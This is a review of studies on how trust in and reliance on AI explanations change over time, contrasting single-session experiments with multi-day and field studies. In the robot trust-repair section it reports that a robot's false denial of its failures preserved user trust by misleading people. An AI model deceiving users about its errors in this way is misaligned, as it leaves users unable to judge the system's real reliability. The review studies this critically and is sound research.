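# Longitudinal and field studies of AI explanations compared with single-session experiments

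## What is measured when people use AI explanations, and for how long

In explainable AI research, an explanation is any information that tells a system's users how it works or why it gave a particular output. Researchers usually hope that explanations will help users, such as doctors, fraud analysts or students, to follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Most experiments that test this have each participant use the system once, sometimes for only ten minutes, whereas people who have such a system at work use it for months and see it fail. Whether the short experiments are a good guide to long-term use depends on what researchers measure and for how long.

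### What an explanation looks like

*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) used a feature-importance explanation, one of the most common forms. Participants played staff at a university support office and decided which second-year students were in danger of dropping out. They saw a table of each student's exam results, family background and tuition payments next to the system's prediction. About half of the participants also saw which three entries had counted most towards that prediction, shown in green or red.

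With images, the equivalent is a heatmap, which colours the parts of the picture that most influenced the output. Some systems describe these influences in words, and others show similar cases instead of giving reasons. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on a plate of food. The system gave its answer with photographs of four plates it classed as similar. Sometimes the photographs revealed an error, as when the system showed sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce for a plate of churros with chocolate.

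All of these are local explanations, which concern a single output. A global explanation describes the whole model, for instance as a list of decision rules. In *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020) caution that both kinds may describe the model unfaithfully, because complex models are often impossible to read directly and a second program produces the explanation. A user can therefore get a right answer with a wrong explanation, or the reverse.

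### Trust, reliance and mental models

Most of this research uses the definition of trust from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. Trust is a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is behaviour, meaning whether the user accepts, checks or overrides the system's advice. Lee and See link the two with a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent that last step. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

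Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire. Buçinca and colleagues had participants rate one statement, "I trust this AI to assess the fat content of food", from 1 to 5. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for people's use of generative AI, describes two longer questionnaires, a 12-item trust scale and a three-item short form that researchers have validated for current AI applications.

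The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the user's final decision matches the system's output. It can overstate the system's influence, since the user might have reached the same answer alone. Some experimenters therefore ask for an answer before showing the advice and record the switch rate, which is how often users who disagreed with the system then change their minds. But answering first may itself change how much people rely on the system. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, people who had to answer first accepted more of the system's wrong advice than people who saw the advice immediately.

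Neither rate accounts for whether the advice was correct, so researchers also measure overreliance, which is accepting the system's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance, which is rejecting it when it is right. Each is best expressed as a share of the cases in which it could have happened. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, describes two finer measures for studies in which users answer before seeing the advice. The first is how often people whose initial answer was wrong switch to correct advice, and the second is how often people whose initial answer was right keep it when the advice is wrong.

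Calibration is the degree to which trust or reliance follows the system's actual reliability. Users can be calibrated overall or case by case, and the second is much harder to achieve. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time and a user accepts 80% of its outputs. Overall, reliance matches reliability exactly. But the user may have accepted all the wrong outputs and rejected a quarter of the right ones, and would then be correct only 60% of the time.

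A mental model is the user's picture of how the system works and when it will fail. Mohseni and colleagues list the ways to measure it: interviews, rating scales, and tests in which the user predicts the system's outputs or failures. Prediction tests measure more than whether users feel they understand. When Buçinca and colleagues asked people to predict the food system's decisions from its explanations, people were right 64% of the time overall, but only about 40% of the time when the explanation contained an error.

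### Why a trust rating cannot stand in for behaviour

A questionnaire takes far less effort than recording what people do, but the most direct evidence suggests that it cannot replace such a record. Spillner and colleagues collected both measures from 298 people in a single online session of about fifteen minutes. Reported trust correlated at r = .25 with both the agreement rate and the switch rate, which means it accounted for about 6% of the variation in each. Two instruments that measure the same thing should correlate at .50 or, on a stricter convention, .70. Participants who thought they knew little about the subject also reported less trust in the system, yet they relied on it as much as everybody else. The stakes were imaginary and the system's answers were prepared in advance, so the exact correlation may not carry over to real work, but it would have to be much higher for the questionnaire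 to be a substitute.

Trust ratings can even be higher for the explanation that helps people correct fewer of the system's errors. In the food experiment, 65 people made their own decisions about the meals with two kinds of explanation, the similar plates and a list of the ingredients the system had recognised. They trusted the system somewhat more with the ingredient lists (3.68 against 3.44 out of 5). But when its recommendation was wrong, they reached the right answer in 48% of cases with the lists and 63% with the similar plates.

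Interviews with students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) suggest one reason why trust and reliance can differ. The students tended to trust AI answers less than those of human experts but to rely on AI answers more. Their trust depended on knowledge and credibility, while their reliance had more to do with social factors, such as the barriers to approaching an expert.

Trust is still relevant, because in the validation work that *Beyond AI Literacy* covers, scores on the three-item scale predicted whether people intended to rely on a system. But in Lee and See's chain, intention comes one step before action. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis, also found only a weak correlation (0.194) between explanations and trust. An explanation may therefore raise trust without changing behaviour, or improve behaviour without affecting trust.

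### Three levels of evaluation

A researcher has to choose the people and the task as well as the measure. The standard classification, from Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), has three levels.

Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher measures a formal property, such as how few features a model uses, as a proxy for the quality of its explanations. This makes most sense when earlier experiments with people have shown that the property matters.

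In human-grounded evaluation, lay people do a simplified task, such as choosing the better of two explanations or predicting the model's output from an input and an explanation. Lay participants are plentiful and inexpensive to recruit, and the experimenter can isolate a general question, such as which explanations people understand under time pressure.

Application-grounded evaluation tests a system with its intended users on the real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the system's help, and the researcher examines the diagnoses. Doshi-Velez and Kim also accept a shortened version of the task, provided that domain experts do it. This kind of evaluation gives the most direct evidence, but it is the most expensive and is uncommon. Raees and Papangelis found lay participants in 20 of their 22 experiments.

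Results from a simpler level of evaluation do not reliably carry over to a more demanding one. Buçinca and colleagues ran the food study once with people who had to predict the system's decision and once with people who had to make their own. Of those predicting, 58% put more trust in the system that displayed similar plates, while 65% of those making their own decisions put more trust in the one that listed ingredients. The researchers suspect that attention made the difference, because people have to study the explanation to predict a system's decision but can ignore it when judging a meal themselves.

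Using real users and real data may not be enough if the task is unrealistic. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) revisited an experiment in which explanations had seemed to help three professional analysts spot fraudulent card payments. The new study hired the same analysts but made the work more realistic. Fraud made up 15% of the transactions, its actual rate, instead of half as in the first study. Mistakes were weighted by their financial cost, and the analysts could refer doubtful cases to a senior colleague, as they did in their jobs. Under these conditions the benefit disappeared, and explanations made the analysts slower without improving their decisions, compared with the system's risk score alone. Explanations did make the analysts more confident. With one explanation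 method, they were fully confident in 36% of their decisions, up from 24%, although they referred no fewer cases to the senior colleague.

### Duration and setting

The three levels do not specify how long a study should last. Duration and setting are separate properties, though they are easy to confuse because "realistic" seems to cover both. Duration is how long the same person uses the system. Setting is whether that person is going about their own work or life, or doing a task that a researcher has arranged. A study can be long but wholly artificial, as when a volunteer logs in every day for a month to judge photographs of food. A field study can last only an hour, as when a researcher sits beside a radiologist during ordinary work.

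| Design | Duration | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Single-session experiment | One sitting, however many trials it contains | Arranged task, online or in a laboratory |
| Multi-session experiment | The same participants return on several occasions | Arranged task |
| Short field study | An hour or a day | The user's own work or daily life |
| Longitudinal field study | Weeks or months, with repeated measurement | The user's own work or daily life |
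| Field experiment | Anything from one shift to many months | The user's own work; chance or the researcher decides who gets which version |

Some studies don't fit neatly into one row of the table. The fraud analysts worked on real transactions in a familiar kind of interface, but the transactions were historical, so no customer lost a sale over a wrong decision. The study was therefore application-grounded but not a field study. Almost all research on calibration falls in the upper part of the table. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveyed 96 papers and counted 40 online studies, 61 laboratory studies and no field studies, although it excluded purely qualitative work, where field observation is more common.

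### What a study of the first week would miss

An invented example shows why duration matters even when the measures are good. One user works for eight weeks with an AI system that gives advice on 100 cases a week and is right on 80 of them. Assume that the user's answer is always correct when they override a wrong output and always wrong when they override a right one.

| | Week 1 | Week 8 |
|---|---|---|
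| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 76 | 78 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | 8 | 14 |
| Agreement rate | 84% | 92% |
| Accuracy of final decisions | 88% | 84% |
| Overreliance | 40% | 70% |
| Underreliance | 5% | 2.5% |

Accuracy counts the right outputs that the user accepts and the wrong ones that the user overrides. It falls from 88% (76 + 12) in week 1 to 84% (78 + 6) in week 8. By week 8 the user agrees with the system more often but makes worse decisions, because accepting two more right outputs does not make up for accepting six more wrong ones. The system alone would score 80%, so the user's contribution has shrunk from eight percentage points to four. A study confined to week 1 would show that the user improves on the system and catches most of its errors. A study that ran to week 8 but recorded only agreement would show growing acceptance, which a manager might well take for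 success.

A single session cannot establish whether real users drift in this way. An effect that appears in the first 15 minutes may later grow, fade or reverse, and part of it may come only from the newness of the display.

Spillner and colleagues did not tell participants which of their decisions were correct, so that feedback would not affect their trust. At work, people tend to find out, sometimes weeks later. Because trust rises and falls with experience, Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, see value in measuring it repeatedly. A single rating at the end of a session cannot distinguish a user who never noticed an error from one who noticed it, lost trust and regained it.

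People may also stop reading explanations over time. The fraud analysts saw several kinds of explanation in sequence, and Amarasinghe and colleagues noticed that the first kind slowed them down more than the random, meaningless ones near the end. They suggest that the analysts had become better at ignoring explanations. The evidence for this is weak because the difference was not significant at the 5% level, the type of explanation changed along with the order, and the analysts escalated more cases in the first condition, each of which added a ten-minute penalty to the measured time. But if users do stop reading explanations, an effect measured in their first session reflects a way of working that they later abandoned.

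## Single-session experiments that track trust through AI errors

Several research teams have had people rate their trust repeatedly during a single session of about an hour, or have recorded each decision, while an AI system worked well, failed and worked well again. The main advantage of this design is that researchers can usually prepare the system's outputs in advance and so control when it fails, how badly and how often. They can also randomly assign explanations to participants, so any difference between groups that is too large to be due to chance must come from the explanation.

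### Ratings taken during the task

Holliday, Wilson and Stumpf (2016), in *User Trust in Intelligent Systems*, criticised studies that measure trust only once, at the end of a task. They gave 15 postgraduates and university staff a program that labels passages of an interview by topic. Participants labelled three passages themselves, and the program then labelled the rest for them to check and correct. One group saw which words and punctuation had led to each label, and the other saw only the labels. The task took 60 to 90 minutes. Participants thought aloud as they worked and, at regular intervals, rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the program with the remaining passages.

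The researchers reported that trust rose and then returned to its starting level with explanations, and declined without them. The published curves come from only four people, two in each group. The researchers chose them because their spoken comments were the most informative, and describe them as representative. Across the two groups, explanations made no significant difference to overall trust, so the pattern in the curves is still a hypothesis.

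The four people's comments are more useful. The two with explanations talked about how well the program was doing, and their trust fell when its labels got worse. The two without explanations kept saying they could not work out how it chose its labels. One of them did not expect the program to be perfect and was bothered mainly by not knowing how it worked. Explanations may therefore change what people base their trust on, even when the average rating stays the same.

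In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), Patricia Kahr and colleagues at Eindhoven University of Technology used a more controlled task. Participants estimated the jail sentence in 20 criminal cases with advice from either an accurate or an inaccurate AI model. Within each group, some participants got human-like explanations and others did not. People trusted the accurate model more. Over the 20 cases, their stated trust in it rose and their use of its advice did not decline. The human-like explanations had no general effect, but they raised trust in the accurate model.

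That is a good result for overall calibration, since the extra trust went to the model that warranted it. But each participant used only one model, so the comparison cannot show whether explanations helped anyone tell that model's good advice from its bad advice.

### Early errors, late errors and first impressions

*The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study, varied the timing of an AI's error. The 208 participants judged each of 14 legal cases before and after seeing the AI's advice, so the researchers could observe how far the advice moved them. The AI gave generally good advice but made an error either early or late in the series. Stated trust fell after both early and late errors but recovered quickly. Reliance fell only after early errors and also recovered. The researchers suggest that a run of good advice makes people more tolerant of an occasional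 mistake.

After a late error, people reported less trust but went on using the advice much as before. Kahr's doctoral thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), likewise reports across several experiments that trust and reliance are related but develop differently. The thesis also cautions that recovery is not always appropriate. If the error reflected a real weakness in the AI, a user who quickly forgets it is worse off.

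Other studies of timing do not all agree. In a student project from a Berlin University Alliance collection, participants found an AI system more trustworthy when its error came early than when it came late, but the timing did not significantly affect how far they followed its advice. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people a classifier that made its errors at the beginning, at the end, at random points or not at all. They warn that a designer could inflate trust by arranging the outputs so that the last one is correct.

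Part of the disagreement may come from when researchers measure trust. A rating taken directly after an error shows how far trust dropped. By the end of the session, people who saw an early error have had time to recover, while those who saw a late error still have it fresh in mind. The same reaction could therefore make early errors look worse in ratings taken right after the error and late errors look worse in ratings taken at the end.

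First impressions can also affect how well people understand a system. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions*, gave students an AI tool that searches cooking videos for actions, such as somebody washing a carrot. The students spent about 20 minutes using it to check whether kitchen staff were following nine rules. Four rules involved things the tool recognised well, four involved things it often got wrong, and one checked whether participants were paying attention. The researchers varied whether students saw the tool's strengths or weaknesses first, and whether it explained its answers. They analysed data from 110 students.

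Students who met the strengths first made more mistakes about the rules, apparently because they relied on the tool too much. Students who met the weaknesses first made fewer mistakes but underestimated the tool's accuracy on what it did well. The effects were modest, and the order explained about 6% of the variation in mistakes. Neither order gave people both good decisions and an accurate mental model. Nourani and colleagues also cite a study by Kim and colleagues that fits the sentencing result, in which early errors reduced reliance while later errors reduced it only temporarily.

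Explanations did not reduce the mistakes, whichever order students had. They did let students finish with fewer searches, and they made students more confident that they could predict the tool's answers. That added confidence was unfounded, because students predicted 60% of the answers correctly with or without explanations, and guessing would have given 50%. The researchers tested understanding only after the task, so they could not tell when the two groups diverged or whether the gap was already closing. Testing whether a first impression lasts until the next day requires experiments with several sessions.

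### Which explanation helps when the system is wrong

The most detailed experiment of this kind put people in the role of airport security staff. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of EXplainable AI on Trust Evolution with AI Error Severity*, recruited members of the public online and analysed data from 280 of them. Each participant checked X-ray images of 39 bags with the help of an AI system that searched for guns, knives and other prohibited items. The system was right about the first 12 bags, wrong about the next three and right about the last 24. Participants earned 15 cents for each correct decision. They could also open a bag to see what was in it, but this added a ten-second delay while a clock counted down from 30 minutes.

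Some participants saw a heatmap, others saw two similar items from the system's training images (for instance, two other knives when it reported a knife), and a control group saw no explanation. The system's three errors were false alarms for half of the participants and misses, where it overlooked a prohibited item, for the other half. The researchers also varied whether explanations appeared for every bag, only for difficult bags or only on request.

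The explanation format mattered mainly while the system was making errors. Participants' odds of agreeing with a wrong output were 70% lower with the heatmap than with the similar items, and their decisions were more accurate. The two formats led to equally accurate decisions while the system was right, so an experiment without errors would not have shown the difference.

Comparison with the control group provides little evidence that heatmaps expose errors. Among the 121 participants who saw either no explanation or one for every bag, those shown heatmaps agreed with the system about as often as those shown no explanation. Participants shown similar items agreed more often than both. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the three groups. It is safer to conclude that the similar items made wrong advice more persuasive.

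This seems to contradict the food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which similar examples were the more helpful format. The difference may be due to what the examples showed. In the food experiment, a photograph of a clearly different dish reveals the mistake. The baggage system only displayed examples of the item it reported, and two pictures of real knives do not help much in deciding whether a third object is a knife. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about earlier studies in which examples had helped, noting that people in those studies could compare examples from several categories.

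The experiment has three phases, which the researchers call trust formation, violation and repair. People's agreement with the system fell sharply during the three errors and then returned to its earlier level. The drop is weak evidence of lost trust, because the researchers had deliberately chosen errors that a novice could spot, and refusing to agree with an obvious error is good judgement. Rejecting correct advice afterwards would be a better sign of damaged trust, but people did little of that. On most questionnaire items, they rated the system more favourably at the end of the session than before it.

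After false alarms, participants agreed with correct outputs slightly less often than after misses, and they judged the system to be more harmful, although missing a weapon is the more dangerous mistake. However, the system could display a heatmap or similar items only when it had found something. With a miss, participants saw only a sentence saying that it had found nothing. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the type of error from the effect of the more vivid explanations that came with false alarms.

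When people could choose whether to see an explanation, their odds of asking for one were 57% lower in the last 24 bags than in the first 12. Wang and colleagues suggest that the errors had made participants less interested in the system's reasons. But everyone saw the errors at the same point, so boredom or hurry could also explain the drop. The fraud analysts in the study by Amarasinghe and colleagues may have lost interest in a similar way. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, though, people who saw explanations only on request reported more trust at the end than people who saw one every time.

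### Explaining a failure afterwards

Explanations can also come after a failure, to try to win back trust. Researchers call this trust repair and compare explanations with responses such as apologies, promises and denials. Many of these experiments use robots, because people are used to hearing a teammate explain a mistake.

In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a 20-minute firefighting game in which they searched a burning building with a robot. Halfway through, the robot refused to help with a fire. It told half of the players only "I'm busy" and told the others that it first had to help someone leave the building. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 at nine points in the game. After the refusal, average trust fell by a similar amount in both groups, from 8.1 to 4.3 without the explanation and from 8.0 to 4.7 with it. By the end of the game, trust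 had recovered to 7.9 among players who got the explanation, but only to 6.2 among the others.

A single rating just after the refusal would have suggested that the explanation was useless. But the robot had not made a mistake and had an excellent excuse, so the result may not carry over to a system that got something wrong, where a truthful explanation has to admit a fault. "I'm busy" is also curt, and its rudeness may explain some of the difference.

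Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, compared four responses to real failures. Participants had 60 deliveries of medicine to make in a simulated hospital. For each one they could send a robot, which succeeded 75% of the time, or steer it themselves. After a failure the robot gave one of four messages:

- a short explanation, such as that it had mixed up the room numbers;
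- a long explanation, such as that a smudge on its camera had confused it and that a member of staff had since cleaned the lens;
- an apology with a promise that the failure would not happen again;
- a denial, which blamed the room information or an absent recipient.

The researchers treated each person's trust as either high or low, inferred it from whether the person sent the robot, and estimated how often each event changed it.

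| Event | Probability that high trust stays high | Probability that low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, then denial | 0.88 | 0 |
| Failure, then short explanation | 0.83 | 0 |
| Failure, then long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Failure, then apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Successful delivery | 1.00 | 0.21 |

Denial was best at preventing a loss of trust, and the long explanation was best at restoring trust that was already low. But a successful delivery was twice as likely to restore it as the best message. These estimates are rough because they come from 16 people, who together would have seen only about 240 failures even if they had sent the robot every time. Every failure came with a message, so we don't know how trust would have changed without one. In the long explanations, the robot also said that somebody had fixed the problem or was fixing it, which may have helped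 more than the length or the detail.

The message that preserves the most trust is not necessarily the best one. A false denial keeps trust high by misleading the user about a robot that fails a quarter of the time, and Mangalindan and colleagues advise against it. If a study counts all recovered trust as a success, its results cannot separate users who have learned when the robot fails from users who have been persuaded to drop a reasonable doubt.

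Trust is harder to repair after repeated failures. Webb and colleagues describe an experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which a robot failed several times and tried apologies, denials, promises and explanations. None restored trust to its original level. The robot kept failing, so trust may not have had time to recover between failures. An assurance that the problem will not recur also becomes less believable each time it does. The hospital experiment could not test this because every delivery involved a robot with a new name, so participants never saw the same robot fail again after giving such an assurance. *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) included another option, a notice that developers have updated the model to correct its errors. Wang and colleagues count such notices among the more promising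 measures.

### Two rules for how trust changes

To compare such experiments, it helps to have a rule that turns a sequence of successes and failures into a level of trust. In a beta model, a user's trust is

trust = a / (a + b)

where a stands for good experience and b for bad experience. Each success adds a fixed amount to a, and each failure adds a fixed amount to b. The more experience a user has, the less a single event matters.

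In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, Chung and Yang (2024) model a person's trust after each trial with a beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion. They use the distribution's average, a / (a + b), as the prediction. Each person has four parameters: the starting values of a and b, which represent earlier experience with automation, and the weights of a success and a failure.

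The alternative is a constant-rate rule, in which each failure removes a fixed share of current trust, however long the user has known the system. This rule is similar to, but simpler than, the linear models that Mangalindan and colleagues list as another common approach. It also resembles their own Markov model, in which the chance that a failure turns high trust into low trust does not depend on how many successes came before. *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, by Li, Lu and Yin, also uses a Markov model.

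An invented example shows how the two rules differ. Suppose that a and b both start at 2, a success adds 1 to a, and a failure adds 2 to b. After eight successes, trust is 10/12, or 0.83. An error then lowers it to 10/14, or 0.71. Under a constant-rate rule with a loss of 30%, the same error would lower it to 0.58.

| First error comes after | Trust before the error | After it, beta rule | After it, constant-rate rule |
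|---|---|---|---|
| 8 successes | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 80 successes | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.68 |

The two rules' predictions differ by 0.13 after eight successes and by 0.27 after 80. Under the beta rule, a long-standing user barely reacts to an error, whereas under the constant-rate rule, such a user loses more trust than a newer one because they have more to lose. This could have serious consequences if a software update broke the system, because experience that makes a user react less to a stray error can also delay the discovery of a real decline. After 80 successes and then five failures in a row, trust would still be 0.87 under the beta rule but only 0.16 under the constant-rate rule.

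The beta rule does not guarantee good calibration in the long run either. If a system is right 80% of the time and failures count double, as in the example, trust settles at 0.67. Trust matches the system's reliability only if the user gives successes and failures equal weight.

The experiments on timing allow a partial test of the two rules. For the same invented user in a session of 14 cases, the beta rule predicts that an error on the third case lowers trust by 0.17 and an error on the twelfth by only 0.10. The constant-rate rule predicts a larger loss from the later error, with drops of 0.20 and 0.26. Kahr and colleagues found that late errors lowered trust less, which favours the beta rule. They also found that people recovered faster from late errors, which fits the beta rule less well, because under that rule the invented user would need four successes to make up fully for the early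 error and 13 for the late one. Recovery from late errors may only appear faster because a smaller loss becomes too small to detect sooner.

Neither rule can explain the lasting effect of first impressions. Under the beta rule, trust depends only on the totals, so the order of events makes no difference. Under the constant-rate rule, recent failures count most, so people who see a system's weaknesses last should be the most sceptical. In the cooking experiment, however, the sceptical students were those who saw the weaknesses first. The students judged accuracy rather than trust, and because they searched freely, they did not all see exactly the same outputs. Still, the result suggests that people interpret later events in light of earlier ones, which neither rule allows for.

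### Differences between individuals

An average trust curve may describe few of the individual participants. Chung and Yang had 130 people use a joystick to keep a circle on a target while an automated detector reported whether drone photographs contained a person. Participants could act on the report or switch screens to check the photographs themselves, which took time away from the joystick task. After each of 100 trials, they learned whether the detector had been right and rated their trust in it. The detector was right between 62% and 70% of the time and gave no explanations.

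The researchers sorted participants by their average trust and by how closely the beta model matched their ratings. They found three groups:

- 91 "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust was fairly high and changed roughly as the model predicts;
- 25 "disbelievers", whose trust was low throughout;
- 14 "oscillators", whose trust swung widely.

The beta model thus described most people well, except the oscillators, who were defined as the people it did not describe. The disbelievers acted on the detector's report without checking in 18% of trials, compared with 42% for the Bayesian decision makers. Their extra checking did not make them significantly better at detecting people, and it lowered their scores on the joystick task.

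The fitted values also imply much slower learning than the invented example, where a and b start at 2. Among the Bayesian decision makers, a started at about 232 and b at about 128 on average, while each success added 2.2 to a and each failure added 1.9 to b. With those values, one failure lowers trust from 0.644 to 0.640. A few extreme individuals can distort such averages, but these averages suggest that many people came with a firm opinion about automation that 100 trials could hardly shift.

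Chung and Yang tried to predict which group a person belonged to from seven characteristics, such as neuroticism and expectations of automation, and were right 70% of the time. But 70% of the participants were Bayesian decision makers, so assigning everyone to that group would have been about as accurate overall, although it would have misclassified all of the disbelievers and oscillators.

### What does not fit into one session

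The two rules differ most for users with long experience, who are rarely represented in these experiments. The sentencing tasks had 20 and 14 cases. The baggage system was right 12 times before its first error, and the drone detector failed in about a third of its trials from the start. No participant in these studies saw a system succeed 80 times in a row and then fail. Someone who consults a reliable system 20 times a day would see 80 straight successes in the first week.

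Single-session experiments also give participants little time to forget an error. The next case follows within seconds or minutes, and the longest interruption in the drone experiment was a five-minute break. At work, a night or a holiday may pass between an error and the next decision, and the user may have forgotten the error or may remember little else. Trust recovery within a session therefore measures how people respond to further successes while the failure is still fresh in their minds.

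The stakes in these experiments are small and often artificial. A failed delivery in the hospital experiment lost participants points, and a wrong decision about a bag cost them 15 cents. In the baggage experiment, two thirds of the bags that the system judged correctly contained a prohibited item, whereas airport staff see very few such items. Someone who expects a prohibited item in most bags will treat the images and the system's alarms differently from someone who has not seen one for weeks. Errors planted for an experiment also tend to be easier to notice than those of a system in use.

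Habits take longer to form than a session lasts. The decline in requests for explanations over 39 bags could be the start of a habit, or just tiredness that would be gone the next morning. Wang and colleagues have begun a field study with US Transportation Security Administration officers, whose training and daily routine may lead them to treat the system's alarms and explanations quite differently.

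## Controlled experiments spread over several days

Researchers have to bring the same people back to find out whether trust recovers overnight, or whether people still read explanations on the third day. Few controlled experiments have done so, and most of those either leave out explanations or show them to everyone, so they cannot isolate the effect of the explanations. The main exception is *Trust Development and Explainability* (Zafari, de Pagter and colleagues, 2024), which reports a week-long experiment in Vienna. The researchers gave explanations to only some participants and made the system fail halfway through.

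### A study assistant that fails on the fourth day

The 171 participants used PLANT, a program that supposedly used AI to pick out the most important passages of a text. In fact, the researchers had chosen the passages themselves, so they could decide when PLANT would go wrong. The experiment took place in the summer of 2021, before ChatGPT was released, when few participants knew much about how such software worked.

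On each of seven working days, participants received a new text about an emerging technology, along with PLANT's selection from it. They could always read the full text, but the selection saved time. They next took a five-question quiz, earning 50 cents for each correct answer on top of a fixed 35 euros. Then they filled in a questionnaire that measured their trust in PLANT as a percentage.

The study randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. The groups differed in whether PLANT made good selections all week or chose the wrong passages on day four, and in whether it offered explanations. From the first day, people with explanations could open a short description of how PLANT worked. If PLANT failed, they also received a notice that one of its language models had malfunctioned and that the problem was now solved. They could press a button to see the cause and a graphic of the passages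 PLANT should have chosen. People without explanations received no notice of the failure.

| Group | People | Trust on day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right, with explanations | 37 | 89.5 | 88.7 | 89.2 |
| Always right, without explanations | 52 | 86.6 | 85.2 | 85.7 |
| Wrong on day 4, with explanations | 46 | 83.9 | 73.4 | 84.8 |
| Wrong on day 4, without explanations | 36 | 84.7 | 75.8 | 79.7 |

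On day four, people who had seen PLANT make a bad selection trusted it 12 points less than people who had not, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But some participants said in interviews afterwards that the bad selection had not bothered them much, because they made allowances for an automated system.

By the next day, people who received explanations had regained all the trust they had lost, while people who did not had regained less than half. Zafari and colleagues still concluded that the data did not support their hypothesis about explanations, because the two groups' trust on day five did not differ significantly (p = 0.19). This seems too cautious, because they had predicted that trust would increase more with explanations. It rose by 11.4 points with them and 3.9 without, a difference that was significant at the 5% level in their own test. But this is one result among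 several from only 82 people, and the five-point gap on day five is compatible with anything from a small disadvantage for explanations to an advantage of about 13 points.

If the effect is real, the explanation may not have caused it. The notice also contained an admission of the fault and an assurance that it was fixed, as did the hospital robot's long explanations. Some participants said they did not understand how PLANT worked even after reading about it, which suggests that the assurance may have mattered more than the details. To separate the two, an experiment would need another group told only that the problem is solved.

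Webb and colleagues found a similar result in the firefighting game, where an explanation did little to soften the initial loss of trust but helped it recover. Zafari and colleagues add that this may also happen when the system is really at fault and a night passes before people use it again. They cannot separate any overnight forgetting from the effect of a new success, because participants rated their trust on day five only after PLANT had given them another good selection.

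### Whether unread explanations raise trust

Zafari and colleagues also report a trend for explanations to make a system seem more trustworthy "even when not accessed". If that were true, a designer could raise trust by offering explanations that nobody opens. That trust would do little to help users recognize when the system is wrong, since they would have learned nothing about how it works.

The evidence for this is thin and comes mainly from 18 interviews and a focus group, in which several participants said they would like explanations to be available even if they did not open them. People can want explanations to be available without trusting the system more because of them. The article does not report how often participants opened the explanations or compare those who opened them with those who ignored them.

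The questionnaires can only be used to compare people who had the option with people who did not. On the first day, average trust was 86.2 with explanations and 85.0 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.56). In the two groups that never saw a failure, trust was about three points higher with explanations, but this was not significant either (p = 0.20). In the other two groups, trust before the failure was slightly lower with explanations. On day three, when PLANT had not yet failed anyone, the difference across all four groups combined was about half a point, with a margin of error of roughly four points.

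The idea is still plausible. Participants said that an explanation's effect depends on whether they already consider its source reliable, and a visible offer to explain might signal openness. A direct test would show only some people a link to an explanation and record who clicks on it.

PLANT's explanations made no detectable difference to trust as long as the system worked well. Similarly, in the airport experiment by Wang and colleagues, the explanation format had little effect on accuracy until the system began to make errors.

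### From information to cue

People's use of explanations may also change over a few days. Bernardo and Seva (2023), in *Evaluating the Effect of Time on Trust Calibration of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, asked people to use photographs to identify species found in the Philippines. On three consecutive days, participants saw 25 photographs, each with an AI system's answer and an explanation, and either accepted the answer or entered their own. For each photograph, they rated the system's usefulness, their emotions and their trust. The analysis covers 103 people.

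The main result is that time "moderates" the path from usefulness to trust, meaning that people's usefulness ratings became less strongly related to their trust in the AI over time. The slope, which is how much more trust people reported for each additional unit of usefulness, fell from 2.43 on the first day to 0.68 on the third.

This does not mean that trust fell. Suppose one user finds the explanations helpful and trusts the AI from the start, while another finds them useless and distrusts it. If the second user then sees the AI get many photographs right, they may come to trust it too, without changing their opinion of the explanations. Average trust would then rise, but the link between usefulness and trust would weaken.

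The link between usefulness and reliance also weakened, from 2.27 to 1.57. The link between emotions and trust stayed about the same, at 1.66 on the first day and 1.81 on the third. Bernardo and Seva also report that trust became less closely tied to reliance, but the evidence is weak because their p-value of 0.046 comes from a one-sided test. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.09.

In interviews, participants said they studied the explanations on the first day to learn the AI's limits. By the third day, most used them as a quick cue and judged them by how confident the explanations made them feel. They also finished about four minutes faster than on the first day, although practice with the task could explain this. These accounts are consistent with the signs of fading attention among the fraud analysts and in the baggage experiment, and suggest that tiredness at the end of a session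 does not fully explain the decline.

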